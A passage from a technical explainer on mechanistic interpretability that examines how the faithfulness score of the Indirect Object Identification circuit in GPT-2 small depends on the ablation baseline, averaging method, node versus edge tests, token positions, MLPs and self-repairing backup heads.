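The second of these results also indicates that a per-order IOI mean would have hidden the role of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. That mean averages over sentences like these, with different names in the same arrangement, so ablating the heads with it should barely affect the model. An experimenter could easily conclude that the circuit doesn't need them. Under ABC means, removing the three Duplicate Token heads lowers the circuit's score from about 3.10 to 0.60.

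To test what "position" means here, Wang and colleagues used a different reference. They substituted S-Inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moves all the names to the right but keeps the distance between S1 and S2 the same. The logit difference was 3.56 before the substitution and 3.57 after, so the heads seem to record how far back the first mention is, not its absolute place in the text. In the "After" template, this distance is six tokens for ABBA and eight for BABA. An ABC sentence has no such distance because no name is repeated, so ABC ablation can't distinguish a relative signal from an absolute one.

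The simplest alternative changes a single word. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the reference sentence is "After Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda used this replacement in their comparison with Gaussian noise. It keeps both names and still repeats one of them, but changes which one is repeated. It therefore isolates the information that distinguishes the two possible answers more precisely than ABC does, because an ABC sentence also introduces unrelated names and removes the repetition.

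The drawback of the swap is that the reference sentence has its own answer, which is wrong for the test sentence. Replacing the S-Inhibition outputs this way gives the −3.16 in the table, while replacing them with ABC means leaves the score near zero. The swap therefore measures both how much the heads normally help the indirect object and how far they can push the model towards the subject.

The swap also leaves every activation before the changed word identical in the two sentences, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. Replacing one of these activations with its counterpart has no effect. The Previous Token heads act at the token after S1, well before S2, so resampling from the swapped sentence can't show whether the circuit depends on them. ABC sentences avoid this problem because they change the names at all three positions.

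Averaging over many swapped sentences would not give a neutral baseline either. The swap turns an ABBA sentence into a BABA one, so the average within a template is the IOI mean for the opposite order, which would contain a consistent position signal pointing to the wrong place. Judging by the "Alice, Bob, Alice" row, putting this mean into the S-Inhibition heads would give a logit difference of around −2.

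ABC is the most sensible of these references for testing a whole circuit because it removes the information that answers the question without supplying a particular wrong answer. The altered-signal datasets are better for finding out what a head contributes once there is reason to think it belongs in the circuit.

### What ABC ablation leaves untested

Both IOI and ABC sentences stop just before a name, so the ABC means of the ablated heads can still carry the information that a name comes next, and the 26 heads in the circuit don't have to compute it. A high score is therefore evidence that these heads can select between Mary and John when the rest of the model supplies that information, but not that they can compute it themselves. To test whether they can, an experimenter would need to replace the ablated heads' outputs with zeros or with their means over web text.

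The mean activations of heads outside the circuit can also supply other information shared by every sentence from a template. For example, the two candidates always appear in the same two positions, and the verb always needs a recipient. If GPT-2 small has a mechanism for finding the people in a sentence, or for detecting that "gave a drink to" needs a person after it, the circuit could omit some of that mechanism's heads without lowering the score.

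ABC ablation also can't show how the circuit behaves on sentences unlike those in either distribution. Wang and colleagues tested prompts in which both names repeat by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", to a prompt about John and Mary, just before John gives something away. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked the subject above the indirect object in 23 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent normally. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, this happened only 0.4 percent of the time, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

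When a sentence mentions both Mary and John twice, the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second mention of each name. IOI and ABC sentences never repeat both names, so the 87 percent score doesn't measure whether the 26 heads would reproduce the model's mistakes.

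## How the average is estimated and the score computed

An experimenter using ABC means must also choose how many ABC sentences to average and how to combine the logit differences from many test sentences into one percentage. Miller and colleagues varied both choices while keeping the same 26 heads at the same token positions, and both affected the score.

### How many ABC sentences to average

The exact ABC mean is an average over every sentence that the templates and word lists can produce, so in practice experimenters estimate it from a sample. Miller and colleagues found that the logit difference recovered by the same heads rises steadily as the sample grows, reaching the published 87 percent with a very small sample and exceeding it with larger ones. They write in their paper that Wang and colleagues used around seven sentences per template in the original experiment. In an online post,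 they report that their replication needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87 percent.

Wang and colleagues may not have meant to use so few prompts per template. Miller and colleagues noticed that the public IOI code divides the number of prompts requested for the mean among all the templates. With 15 templates, someone who asked for 100 prompts would get six or seven per template. The original experiments ran on a different codebase, but Miller and colleagues think the two probably share this code.

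One hypothesis for why the sample size matters is that a mean over a few sentences still contains traces of the names in them, and these traces may push the model towards particular wrong answers. A mean over many sentences only removes information, as intended. These traces also don't average out across heads, because the means for all heads come from the same few sentences. If Carol is the third name in one of seven sentences, every ablated head that carries that name contributes a seventh of its "Carol" output.

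This hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. If the path were purely additive, the errors in the logit difference would cancel on average, as they do under resample ablation. A noisy mean must therefore lower the average score through a nonlinear part of the model, and attention is an obvious candidate.

In the earlier example of a Name Mover, resampling lowered its average attention to the IO name from 88 percent to 74. The disturbance shrinks as the experimenter averages over more sentences:

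| ABC sentences averaged | Average attention to the IO name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74 percent |
| 4 | 84 percent |
| 7 | 86 percent |
| all (exact mean) | 88 percent |

The first row is a resample, so increasing the sample size gradually moves the experiment from resample ablation to mean ablation. The same mechanism could explain both the effect of sample size and the lower scores that Miller and colleagues found with resampling, though they did not test whether attention is responsible.

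Averaging over a large sample takes little compute, because the model has to run only once on each ABC sentence and the experimenter can reuse the resulting means for every test sentence. Miller and colleagues averaged over 100 ABC prompts when they compared mean ablation with other methods, so their mean-ablation scores are not directly comparable with the original 87 percent.

### Two ways to compute the percentage

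Let c(x) be the circuit's logit difference on a single prompt x, and m(x) the full model's. An experimenter can average first and then divide, or divide first and then average:

ratio of means = 100 × E[c(x)] / E[m(x)]

mean of ratios = 100 × E[c(x) / m(x)]

The published 87 percent is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios gives substantially higher percentages for the same circuit. An invented example with two prompts shows how this can happen:

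| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 200 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.5 | 150 |

The mean of ratios is 150 percent. The ratio of means is 2.5 / 2.25, or 111 percent, because it weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, and the first prompt therefore counts eight times as much as the second. In general, if r(x) = c(x) / m(x), then

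E[c] / E[m] = E[r] + Cov(m, r) / E[m]

Since E[m] is positive for this task, the mean of ratios is higher whenever the covariance is negative. The result from Miller and colleagues therefore implies that the circuit tends to recover a larger percentage on prompts where the full model prefers the IO name less strongly. A few extreme prompts could produce this pattern.

A reviewer raised the issue when Wang and colleagues submitted their study to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues replied that averaging is linear, so the average difference in logits equals the difference in average logits. The gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model is therefore the same either way, but the argument doesn't extend to division, because E[1/y] generally doesn't equal 1/E[y].

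Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which the full model's logit difference is always either 1 or −1 and averages one billionth, while the circuit's is always 1. The ratio of means, before conversion to a percentage, is a billion, but the mean of ratios must be between −1 and 1.

In this case the ratio of means gives the absurd result, because the model's average is close to zero. On the IOI task the average is 3.56, and only individual prompts come close to zero. Miller and colleagues consider the mean of ratios more natural, and it does treat each prompt as a separate test of the circuit. But the ratio of means is more stable on the IOI task, so Wang and colleagues probably made the better choice, even if their reply to the reviewer was wrong.

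The function documented in *Experiment utils* has a setting for this choice. The default, the mean of ratios, gives a number that isn't comparable with the 87 percent. Because the function runs one template in one name order at a time, a researcher can also compute a ratio of means for each of these groups and then average the ratios. This weights every group equally, however strongly the full model prefers the IO name in it.

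### Differences between name orders

When Miller and colleagues separated the two prompt orders, the circuit scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts with both ways of computing the percentage. Wang and colleagues had combined the two orders, so their score depends partly on the mix. Suppose the full model does equally well on both orders, and the circuit recovers 97 percent on BABA and 77 percent on ABBA. A test set with equal numbers of each would give 87 percent, and one that is three-quarters BABA would give 92 percent.

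Similar differences may exist between templates, or between sentences with different objects. Replying to a reader online, Variengien explained that the IOI study always averaged its results over the full distribution and did not investigate how individual examples differ. He thought that GPT-2 small might use different circuits for different sentence structures. The object's meaning could also matter, since a bone could plausibly be given to "a dog" while a kiss is more likely to go to a person, and additional components might bring in this information. He expected each of these circuits to be a variation on the published one, but acknowledged that the published circuit is incomplete in the sense that it can't explain the full distribution of the model's outputs.

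### Differences between single prompts

Scores vary much more across single prompts. Miller and colleagues report that the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, is up to 50 percentage points wide. A few extreme outliers have scores in the tens of thousands of percent. In their post they add that few prompts score close to 100 percent.

The outliers come from dividing by very small numbers. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000 percent of the model's logit difference, even though 2 is well below the model's usual 3.56. GPT-2 small prefers the subject's name on 0.7 percent of IOI sentences, so some of its logit differences are negative, and some are likely to be very close to zero.

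The percentage is also hard to interpret when the full model's difference is negative. If the full model's difference is −0.01 and the circuit's is still 2, the score is −20,000 percent, even though the circuit gives a higher logit to the right name and the full model to the wrong one. If both give a higher logit to the subject by the same amount, the score is 100 percent, although both are wrong.

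A single prompt on which the full model scores close to zero can dominate the mean of the ratios of circuit score to full-model score. For example, if the full model scores 3.56 and the circuit 3.10 on each of 99 prompts, and the full model scores 0.01 and the circuit 2 on the hundredth, the mean of ratios is 286 percent. The ratio of means is 88 percent, and the median ratio is 87 percent.

Testing more prompts doesn't necessarily stabilize the mean of ratios. If the model's logit differences were spread continuously across zero, and the circuit's did not shrink with them, the mean of ratios would have no finite expected value. The average would keep jumping whenever the model's logit difference on a new prompt was close enough to zero. The IOI templates can produce only a finite number of sentences, so the average exists, but a handful of sentences could largely determine it.

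The interquartile range, which outliers barely affect, is therefore better evidence against the circuit than the outliers are. With a range of 50 points, a quarter of the prompts might score below 65 percent and another quarter above 115. An average near 100 percent shows that the circuit prefers the IO name about as strongly as the model does over the whole set of prompts, but not that they agree on individual prompts. If the model were equally confident on every prompt, a circuit that recovered nothing on half of them and 200 percent on the other half would also average 100 percent.

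Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's score should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average. Otherwise, heads may be chosen partly because very high and very low scores balance out in the average. They recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average.

Some of the variation could be harmless, however. Suppose that GPT-2 small generally assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and that heads outside the circuit cause this preference. The full model might have a logit difference of 5 when Mary is the right answer and 2 when John is, while the circuit has 3.5 in both cases. The circuit then recovers 70 percent on the first prompt and 175 percent on the second, even though it omits nothing the model uses to identify who receives the drink. The ratio of means is 100 percent because the preference cancels out, but the mean of ratios is about 123 percent,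 so such preferences could also explain part of the gap between the two measures. An experimenter could check for this by exchanging the two names throughout each prompt and averaging the logit differences for each pair, since any spread that remained would be harder to explain as harmless.

Variengien also found a wide spread when he applied causal scrubbing to the circuit. The logit difference averaged 1.854, with a standard deviation of 2.127. Small denominators can't explain this spread, because these logit differences aren't divided by the full model's score on each prompt. If the differences were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would prefer the subject's name on about 19 percent of prompts. But part of the spread must come from causal scrubbing itself, which adds activations from randomly chosen sentences. Mean ablation doesn't add this variation, so its spread could well be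 smaller.

### Two scores for the same circuit

The November 2022 preprint of the IOI study contains two different scores for the complete circuit. The main text puts it at 87 percent of the full model's score, which corresponds to a logit difference of 3.10. In an appendix table, Wang and colleagues list the circuit's score before and after removing each head in the minimality tests. For head 9.9, the set K of heads already removed is empty, so the "before" score should be the score of the complete circuit, but the table lists 2.62, or 74 percent of the full model's score. It is unclear why the two figures differ.

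Other entries in the table fit 2.62 better than 3.10. Removing Negative Name Mover 11.10 gives a score of 3.13, removing 10.7 gives 3.27, and removing both gives 4.07. Starting from 2.62, these are increases of 0.51, 0.65 and 1.45, so removing either head has a clear effect, and removing both has a somewhat larger effect than the sum of the two. Starting from 3.10, the increases are 0.03, 0.17 and 0.97, so removing either head would have very little effect unless the other was also removed. That is possible, since heads in this circuit do compensate for one another, but it seems more likely that Wang and colleagues computed the whole table with a circuit that scored 2.62.

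The minimality scores don't depend on which figure is right, because each compares two entries in the table. But the discrepancy matters when comparing an entry with the headline result. For example, removing the three Duplicate Token heads leaves a score of 0.60, which is 2.50 below the score in the main text but only 2.02 below the one in the table. The 0.48 difference between the two starting points is 12 times the effect that the table shows for Backup Name Mover heads 9.0 and 11.9.

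Wang and colleagues' preprint describes a circuit of 26 heads, but their abstract on the ICLR website describes one of 28. Anyone comparing a new score with the original should therefore check the list of heads, as well as the sample size and averaging method.

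## Ablating heads or edges, at chosen positions or at all

Before ablating anything, an experimenter must decide what counts as one part of the model and which parts to overwrite. Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation experiment, including the replacement value. The table shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they tested the finished IOI circuit.

| Choice | Some alternatives | IOI study |
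|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, MLPs, single neurons | heads |
| Component type | nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Value | zero, noise, mean, resample | ABC mean |
| Token positions | treat a head as one member everywhere, or separately at each position | separately at each position |
| Direction | damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | damage a clean run |
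| Set | the circuit, or its complement | complement |

No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compare made the same six choices.

A clean run uses a task sentence, and a corrupted run uses one without the information needed for the task, such as an ABC sentence. Wang and colleagues started from clean runs and ablated everything outside the circuit, expecting the model to keep performing the task. They could instead have started from corrupted runs and given the circuit's heads their clean outputs, expecting performance to return. That test is more lenient because heads outside the circuit can read the clean outputs from the residual stream and pass the information on by routes that the circuit doesn't include. In the test they used, the outside heads output only their ABC means, so they can't pass this information on.

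### What a node test leaves connected

Wang and colleagues traced connections with path patching and drew them as the edges of the circuit graph, but they tested the circuit with node ablation, which replaces a head's output for every later component. Edge ablation replaces that output only in the input to one later component.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the difference is easy to write down. Let v be a component that reads the stream at some position, and let u run over everything that has written there before it:

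node test: input to v = Σ a_u(x) for u in C + Σ ã_u for u not in C

edge test: input to v = Σ a_u(x) for u → v in C + Σ ã_u for u → v not in C

In the node test, all the heads in a layer read the same vector at a given position. In the edge test, each head can receive a different vector, and so can a single head's query, key and value.

In both tests, the heads outside the circuit contribute only their replacement values, but only the node test leaves every connection between the remaining components open. Given their layers and positions, the circuit's 26 heads form 290 pairs in which one head could feed another directly. Judging by the head classes, Wang and colleagues appear to claim about 88 of these pairs: Previous Token to Induction, Duplicate Token and Induction to S-Inhibition, and S-Inhibition to the 13 heads that move names. The node test therefore leaves about 200 unclaimed pairs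 connected.

One of them runs from Previous Token head 4.11 to Name Mover 9.9. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the token after S1 is "went", and head 4.11 writes information about "John" there. According to the circuit, this information reaches 9.9 only indirectly. Induction heads use it to find the earlier mention of John, and they inform the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the query of 9.9. The two tests treat the direct connection differently:

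1. In both tests, 4.11 runs normally and writes about John at "went", and the Induction heads read what it wrote.
2. To decide where to attend, 9.9 forms a key and a value at every earlier position, including "went".
3. In the node test, it forms them from a residual stream that contains the real output of 4.11, so it can pick up information about John directly.
4. In the edge test, the experimenter gives 9.9 a version of the stream in which the ABC mean has replaced the output of 4.11. The information can now reach it only through the Induction and S-Inhibition heads.

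Cutting the direct connection could raise or lower the score. Suppose 9.9 puts 80 percent of its attention on "Mary" and 10 percent on "went", and copying a name with full attention adds 4 to that name's logit. If 9.9 can read "John" at "went" in the node test, it contributes 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8 to the logit difference. In the edge test, it contributes 3.2 if its attention stays the same. But if the direct signal from 4.11 normally helps 9.9 avoid the subject, cutting the connection will lower the score.

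Variengien gives a similar example to explain why causal scrubbing is stricter than the original test. With node ablation, the Name Movers at END can still receive the correct output of the Induction heads at S2, although the circuit has no such connection.

### Scores for nodes and edges

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with edges instead of nodes, using the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified. The scores were much higher than with nodes. The median was well over 100 percent of the model's logit difference, and the average was close to 150 percent. They find this worrying because ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches the hypothesis Wang and colleagues proposed.

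They don't identify which edges cause the rise, but the Negative Name Movers may be involved. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three Name Movers, the Negative Name Movers suppressed the IO name less strongly, and head 10.7 even began to promote it, so the Negative heads seem to respond to what the Name Movers write. If the list of edges omits this connection, edge ablation keeps the Name Movers' output from reaching the Negative heads and could weaken their suppression in the same way. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since removing both Negative heads from the circuit brought its score to only 114 percent.

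A score of 150 percent is as far from the model's logit difference as a score of 50 percent. The circuit's logit difference would be 5.34, which is 1.78 above the model's. That gap is almost four times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported. The odds in favour of the IO name would be about 200 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 for the model. Something in GPT-2 small keeps its logit difference smaller, and the 26 heads with only their claimed connections don't reproduce that effect.

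Overshooting also causes trouble for algorithms that search for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the result by less than a chosen threshold. When ACDC and two other algorithms used the logit difference as their target, some of the resulting IOI circuits had logit differences above 15. Setting ACDC to match the model's logit difference instead made it unstable, because it removed components it would otherwise have kept whenever the circuit's logit difference was above the model's. Conmy and colleagues prefer the KL divergence, which compares the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the model's and is zero only when they match, so a circuit that is too confident scores badly.

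### Mean against resample

Miller and colleagues ran both the node and the edge tests with resampled ABC activations and found lower scores. For nodes, a t-test gave p = 0.00001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two baselines gave the same average. For edges, the difference was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the baselines agree, because the scores vary so much between prompts that the test could easily miss a real difference.

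A more recent measurement comes from Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Their score compares the circuit with an empty circuit as well as with the model:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

On the IOI task, m is the average logit difference, and the subscripts stand for the circuit, the empty circuit (with everything ablated) and the model. The empty circuit scores 0 and the model scores 1. After ABC ablation, the empty circuit's logit difference should be near zero, so F should be close to the logit difference recovered. Zhang and colleagues tested the original 26 heads and circuits discovered automatically by three methods: ACDC; EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of edges; and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep.

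| Circuit | Members | ABC mean | ABC resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 |

Switching from mean to resample ablation removes about a third of the original circuit's score. The Edge Pruning circuits match the model almost exactly under resample ablation but exceed its score by 49 percent under mean ablation, about as much as the original circuit does when Miller and colleagues test its edges. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits whose resample scores reached 0.85. A circuit may need a stronger preference for the right name when it has to overcome random names from other sentences than when it runs alongside averages.

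Resampling also changes which prompts the original circuit gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit picks the same name as the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2 percent of those the model gets wrong. Under resampling, the figures are 91.2 and 40.6 percent. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that makes more mistakes of every kind will share more of the model's mistakes by chance, so the higher match on errors doesn't necessarily make resampling the better test of how errors arise.

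### The same head at different positions

Wang and colleagues count a head separately at each position, so Name Mover 9.9 belongs to the circuit at END but not at S2, where the test replaces its output with the ABC mean. The head has the same weights at both positions but forms a different query at each. Its output at END can affect the prediction directly, but its output at S2 can affect the prediction only if a head in a later layer carries the information to END.

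Miller and colleagues compared this with a test in which each head is either in the circuit at all token positions or outside it at all of them. The experimenter ablates the 118 heads outside the circuit at every position and leaves the 26 circuit heads intact.

Scores were consistently lower at all positions than at specific ones, for both nodes and edges, which is surprising because the all-positions test leaves more of the model intact. The heads' activity outside their assigned positions must, on balance, reduce the circuit's preference for the IO name. A lower score can make the edge version more faithful to the model, since it starts near 150 percent, but it makes the original node version, at 87 percent, less faithful.

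Treating positions separately had the opposite effect in a circuit from Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, which predicts the next argument name in a function's documentation. They described the circuit in terms of edges and positions, but tested it by resampling nodes without separating positions. The circuit gave the right argument the highest logit on 58 percent of prompts, compared with 56 percent for the full model. When Miller and colleagues kept the heads only at their specified positions, the score fell sharply, which suggests that the heads also matter a good deal at other positions. When they ablated edges, the circuit did much better with mean activations than with resampled ones. Miller and colleagues point out that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled edges, and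 more if they had mean-ablated them.

Resampling doesn't always give docstring circuits lower scores than mean ablation either. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the original circuit scored 1.017 with mean ablation and 0.765 with resampling, but an ACDC circuit of 129 edges scored 0.729 with mean ablation and 0.918 with resampling.

The docstring circuit also shows why one might treat the same head at different positions as separate members of a circuit. Its head 1.4 does two jobs. At the comma after an argument in the function's definition, it attends back a few tokens and copies information about that argument. At the end of the prompt, it acts as an induction head and finds the argument named in the previous line of the documentation. Listing head 1.4 once doesn't distinguish these jobs, and ablating it at every position disrupts both.

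### Searching with positions

Automatic searches usually merge positions, which can distort their rankings of edges. Suppose one edge has an importance of +100 at S2 and −95 at END. Its scores add up to 5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 2 at each of 14 positions and totals 28. Small scores at many positions can also outrank a single large one. An edge that scores 20 at one position and 0 elsewhere would rank below the edge that totals 28.

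In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how merging positions changes which edges rank highest on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1 percent of the edges in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent when they applied a single ranking method to different subsets of the data. Ranking each edge by its highest score at any position, instead of its total, changed 17.5 percent of the top edges, compared with 3.6 percent for different subsets. At least by these measures, merging positions can noticeably change the circuit found for the same model and task.

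Their alternative extends edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an edge without running a separate experiment for each one:

effect of edge u → v ≈ (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u is the sender's output on the task sentence, z*_u is its output on the corrupted sentence, and ∇_v M is the gradient of the measured result M with respect to the receiver's input. This formula covers only edges within one position. To follow information between positions, Haklay and colleagues also score each head's query, and its key and value at every position it can attend to. They recalculate the head's output with each corrupted query, key or value in turn, and multiply the change by the gradient of M with respect to that output.

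To combine sentences of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans, such as the first name or the place, and add up the scores within each span. A language model can produce the labels. On the IOI task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the position-aware circuits reached high agreement with the model's top prediction at much smaller sizes than the position-merged ones. These tests used only prompts that the model answers correctly. The method requires the spans to come in the same order in every sentence. So if the labels are IO and S1, ABBA and BABA sentences need separate circuits, whereas the original circuit uses one list of members for both.

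Zhang and colleagues searched for what the original circuit is missing, treating each of the 144 heads at each of 25 positions as a separate possible member. This left 3,574 candidates besides the original 26, and they added 63 of them. On 26,000 new sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2 percent, while its agreement on the sentences the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The enlarged circuit has 89 members, more than three times as many as the original, but this is still a small fraction of all head-position pairs.

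### What happens to the MLPs

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. In path patching, they also counted a route from one head through an MLP to another head as a direct connection, so an arrow between two heads in their diagram can include processing by any MLPs in between.

Knocking out the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model gives the subject's name a higher logit than the indirect object's. Knocking out any other single MLP has little effect, but knocking out all the later ones together gives the logit difference of −1.1 mentioned earlier.

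The first MLP may matter so much because it converts names into a form that later heads can use. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the Name Movers copy names, they used the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, instead of the name's raw embedding, as input. The name was then among the heads' top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time. It is less clear why the logit difference becomes negative instead of falling to zero. The ablated model may still tend to repeat names from the sentence but be unable to exclude the duplicate, which would favor the subject's name because it appears twice.

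*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in an ABBA sentence where the indirect object is Justin, five MLPs and head 0.8 mark the token "Justin" as a proper noun. The final "to" carries a matching signal, which makes Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to "Justin". The original circuit doesn't include head 0.8, but the node test probably wouldn't reveal the omission. Every ABC sentence from the template has a proper noun at the same position, so replacing the head's output with its ABC mean should preserve the mark, and the MLPs can still add it too.

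Variengien tested how much the circuit depends on these free MLPs. His causal scrubbing experiment that recovered 50 percent of the logit difference allowed MLPs on every path of the circuit. He then let the circuit's heads influence one another only directly, and allowed MLPs only on some of the paths from the embeddings to the heads. The logit difference fell from 1.854 to 0.831, which is 22 percent of the full model's. With 100 sentences and a standard deviation of 2.127, each average has a standard error of about 0.21, so the fall is unlikely to be noise. Variengien still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths matter.

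Conmy and colleagues needed a version of the circuit with explicit MLPs to check whether ACDC could rediscover it. They split each head into query, key and value, connected every head in one class to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. They merged token positions, so each edge is included at every position in the sentence. The result has 1,041 edges, about 3 percent of the 32,923 in their graph of GPT-2 small. The 88 claimed pairs of heads can account for at most 264 of these, even if each pair uses the query, key and value, so most of the edges must have at least one end that isn't a head, mainly an MLP.

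This circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79 percent of the model's 4.11 on the same sentences. Its KL divergence from the model is 0.44. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, tokens with high probability under the model typically have about 1.5 times the probability that the circuit gives them.

The 79 percent can't be compared directly with the 87 percent for nodes or the 150 percent for edges. Conmy and colleagues merged positions and used activations from individual ABC sentences, both of which lowered scores in Miller and colleagues' experiments. They also used only 50 sentences, all from one template, on which the model's logit difference exceeds its overall average of 3.56.

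## Which heads count as part of the circuit under each baseline

The replacement value can change which heads are in the circuit as well as the circuit's score. Eight of the 26 heads are included only because of how they behaved during an ablation. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers to check for other heads with the same job, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated their path patching search with the Name Movers still knocked out and found that heads that had hardly mattered before were now the main contributors.

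Wang and colleagues called eight of these heads Backup Name Movers. To qualify, a head needed an effect of more than 2 percent and could not belong to another class. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The total of 26 therefore depends partly on where they set the cutoff. It also depends on two replacement values, an ABC mean for the Name Movers and activations from single ABC sentences for the head under test.

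In the intact model, four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) have attention patterns much like those of the Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both names. Head 11.2 attends more to S1, and 9.7 attends to S2.

Two of the Backup Name Movers, 9.0 and 9.7, can't literally be backups, because their output doesn't change when the Name Movers are knocked out. The Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10, and heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing the Name Movers can't affect what any other head in layer 9 computes. The measured effect of 9.0 and 9.7 on the logits can still grow, because later MLPs and the final layer norm may process their output differently once the Name Movers' output is gone.

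### What compensates for the missing heads

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of it to the Negative Name Movers, which were already in the circuit. The paper found that on ordinary web text, one of these heads, 10.7, mostly suppresses repeated words. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. In an IOI sentence, the Name Movers predict "Mary" and 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary" in response. Without the Name Movers, 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, which offsets part of the drop in that logit.

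To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues knocked out the three Name Movers and compared every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). The share of self-repair due to head c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the later heads. The two Negative Name Movers account for 39 percent. The backup heads respond through a different mechanism, which McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain. They also found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause of self-repair, is probably not the whole explanation.

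Self-repair can occur when the replacement value is a resampled activation instead of a mean. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when each head's activation in another model, Pythia-1B, was replaced with a resampled one, many heads in later layers showed self-repair over a million tokens of the model's training data. It reports the same result across model sizes and families. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still had a small but noticeable effect.

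*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) appears to use zero ablation, since it describes ablation as zeroing a component's contribution to the residual stream. In its experiments on GPT-2 small, removing the three Name Movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or 11 percent. This is about twice the 5 percent change that Wang and colleagues found with mean ablation. However, the starting values suggest that the test sentences also differed, so the larger change may not be due to the ablation method.

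Copy suppression by 10.7 should contribute a similar amount to self-repair whether the Name Movers are mean-ablated or resampled from ABC sentences. An averaged Name Mover predicts no particular name, so 10.7 has little to suppress. A Name Mover resampled from an ABC sentence might predict "Alice", but "Alice" doesn't appear in the test sentence, so 10.7 has nothing to attend back to. But if the replacement comes from a sentence in which Mary gives John the drink, the Name Movers will predict "John", which does appear in the test sentence. 10.7 should then push "John" down, which raises the logit difference and hides more of the damage. The backup heads' mechanism is less clear, so there is no comparable prediction for them.

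### Finding heads that are dormant

A backup head can be almost impossible to find in the intact model. If it does nothing while the Name Movers are working, ablating it has no effect, just as with an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can look identical to any method that scores each head separately on the intact model, using its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it. Their own method scores a head u by how much its effect grows once a chosen set S has gone:

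growth = (effect of ablating u with S already removed) − (effect of ablating u with S in place)

The effect is the squared size of the change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. When S is the set of three Name Movers, 141 heads remain to be ranked, including the eight published backups.

Gong and colleagues evaluate rankings by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their method scored 0.941, meaning that an average of about eight of the 133 other heads ranked above each backup. Ranking heads by ablating each one in the intact model scored 0.603. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, with an average of about 45 other heads ranked above each backup.

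The result is specific to the Name Movers. When Gong and colleagues replaced them with other sets of three heads that did similar damage when removed, the AUC fell to about 0.40. They used the 16 closest matches from 5,000 random sets. Adding the heads their method selected to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. This second result is useful because it doesn't depend on the published list.

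The AUC depends on the list, and the new method resembles the procedure that produced it, since both remove the Name Movers and look for heads that become important. A measure even closer to the original procedure, the change in each head's direct effect on the two names' logits, scored 0.971. A high score here partly reflects agreement between two similar procedures, and it can't show whether a 2 percent cutoff picked the right eight heads.

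### Replacing a name or adding noise

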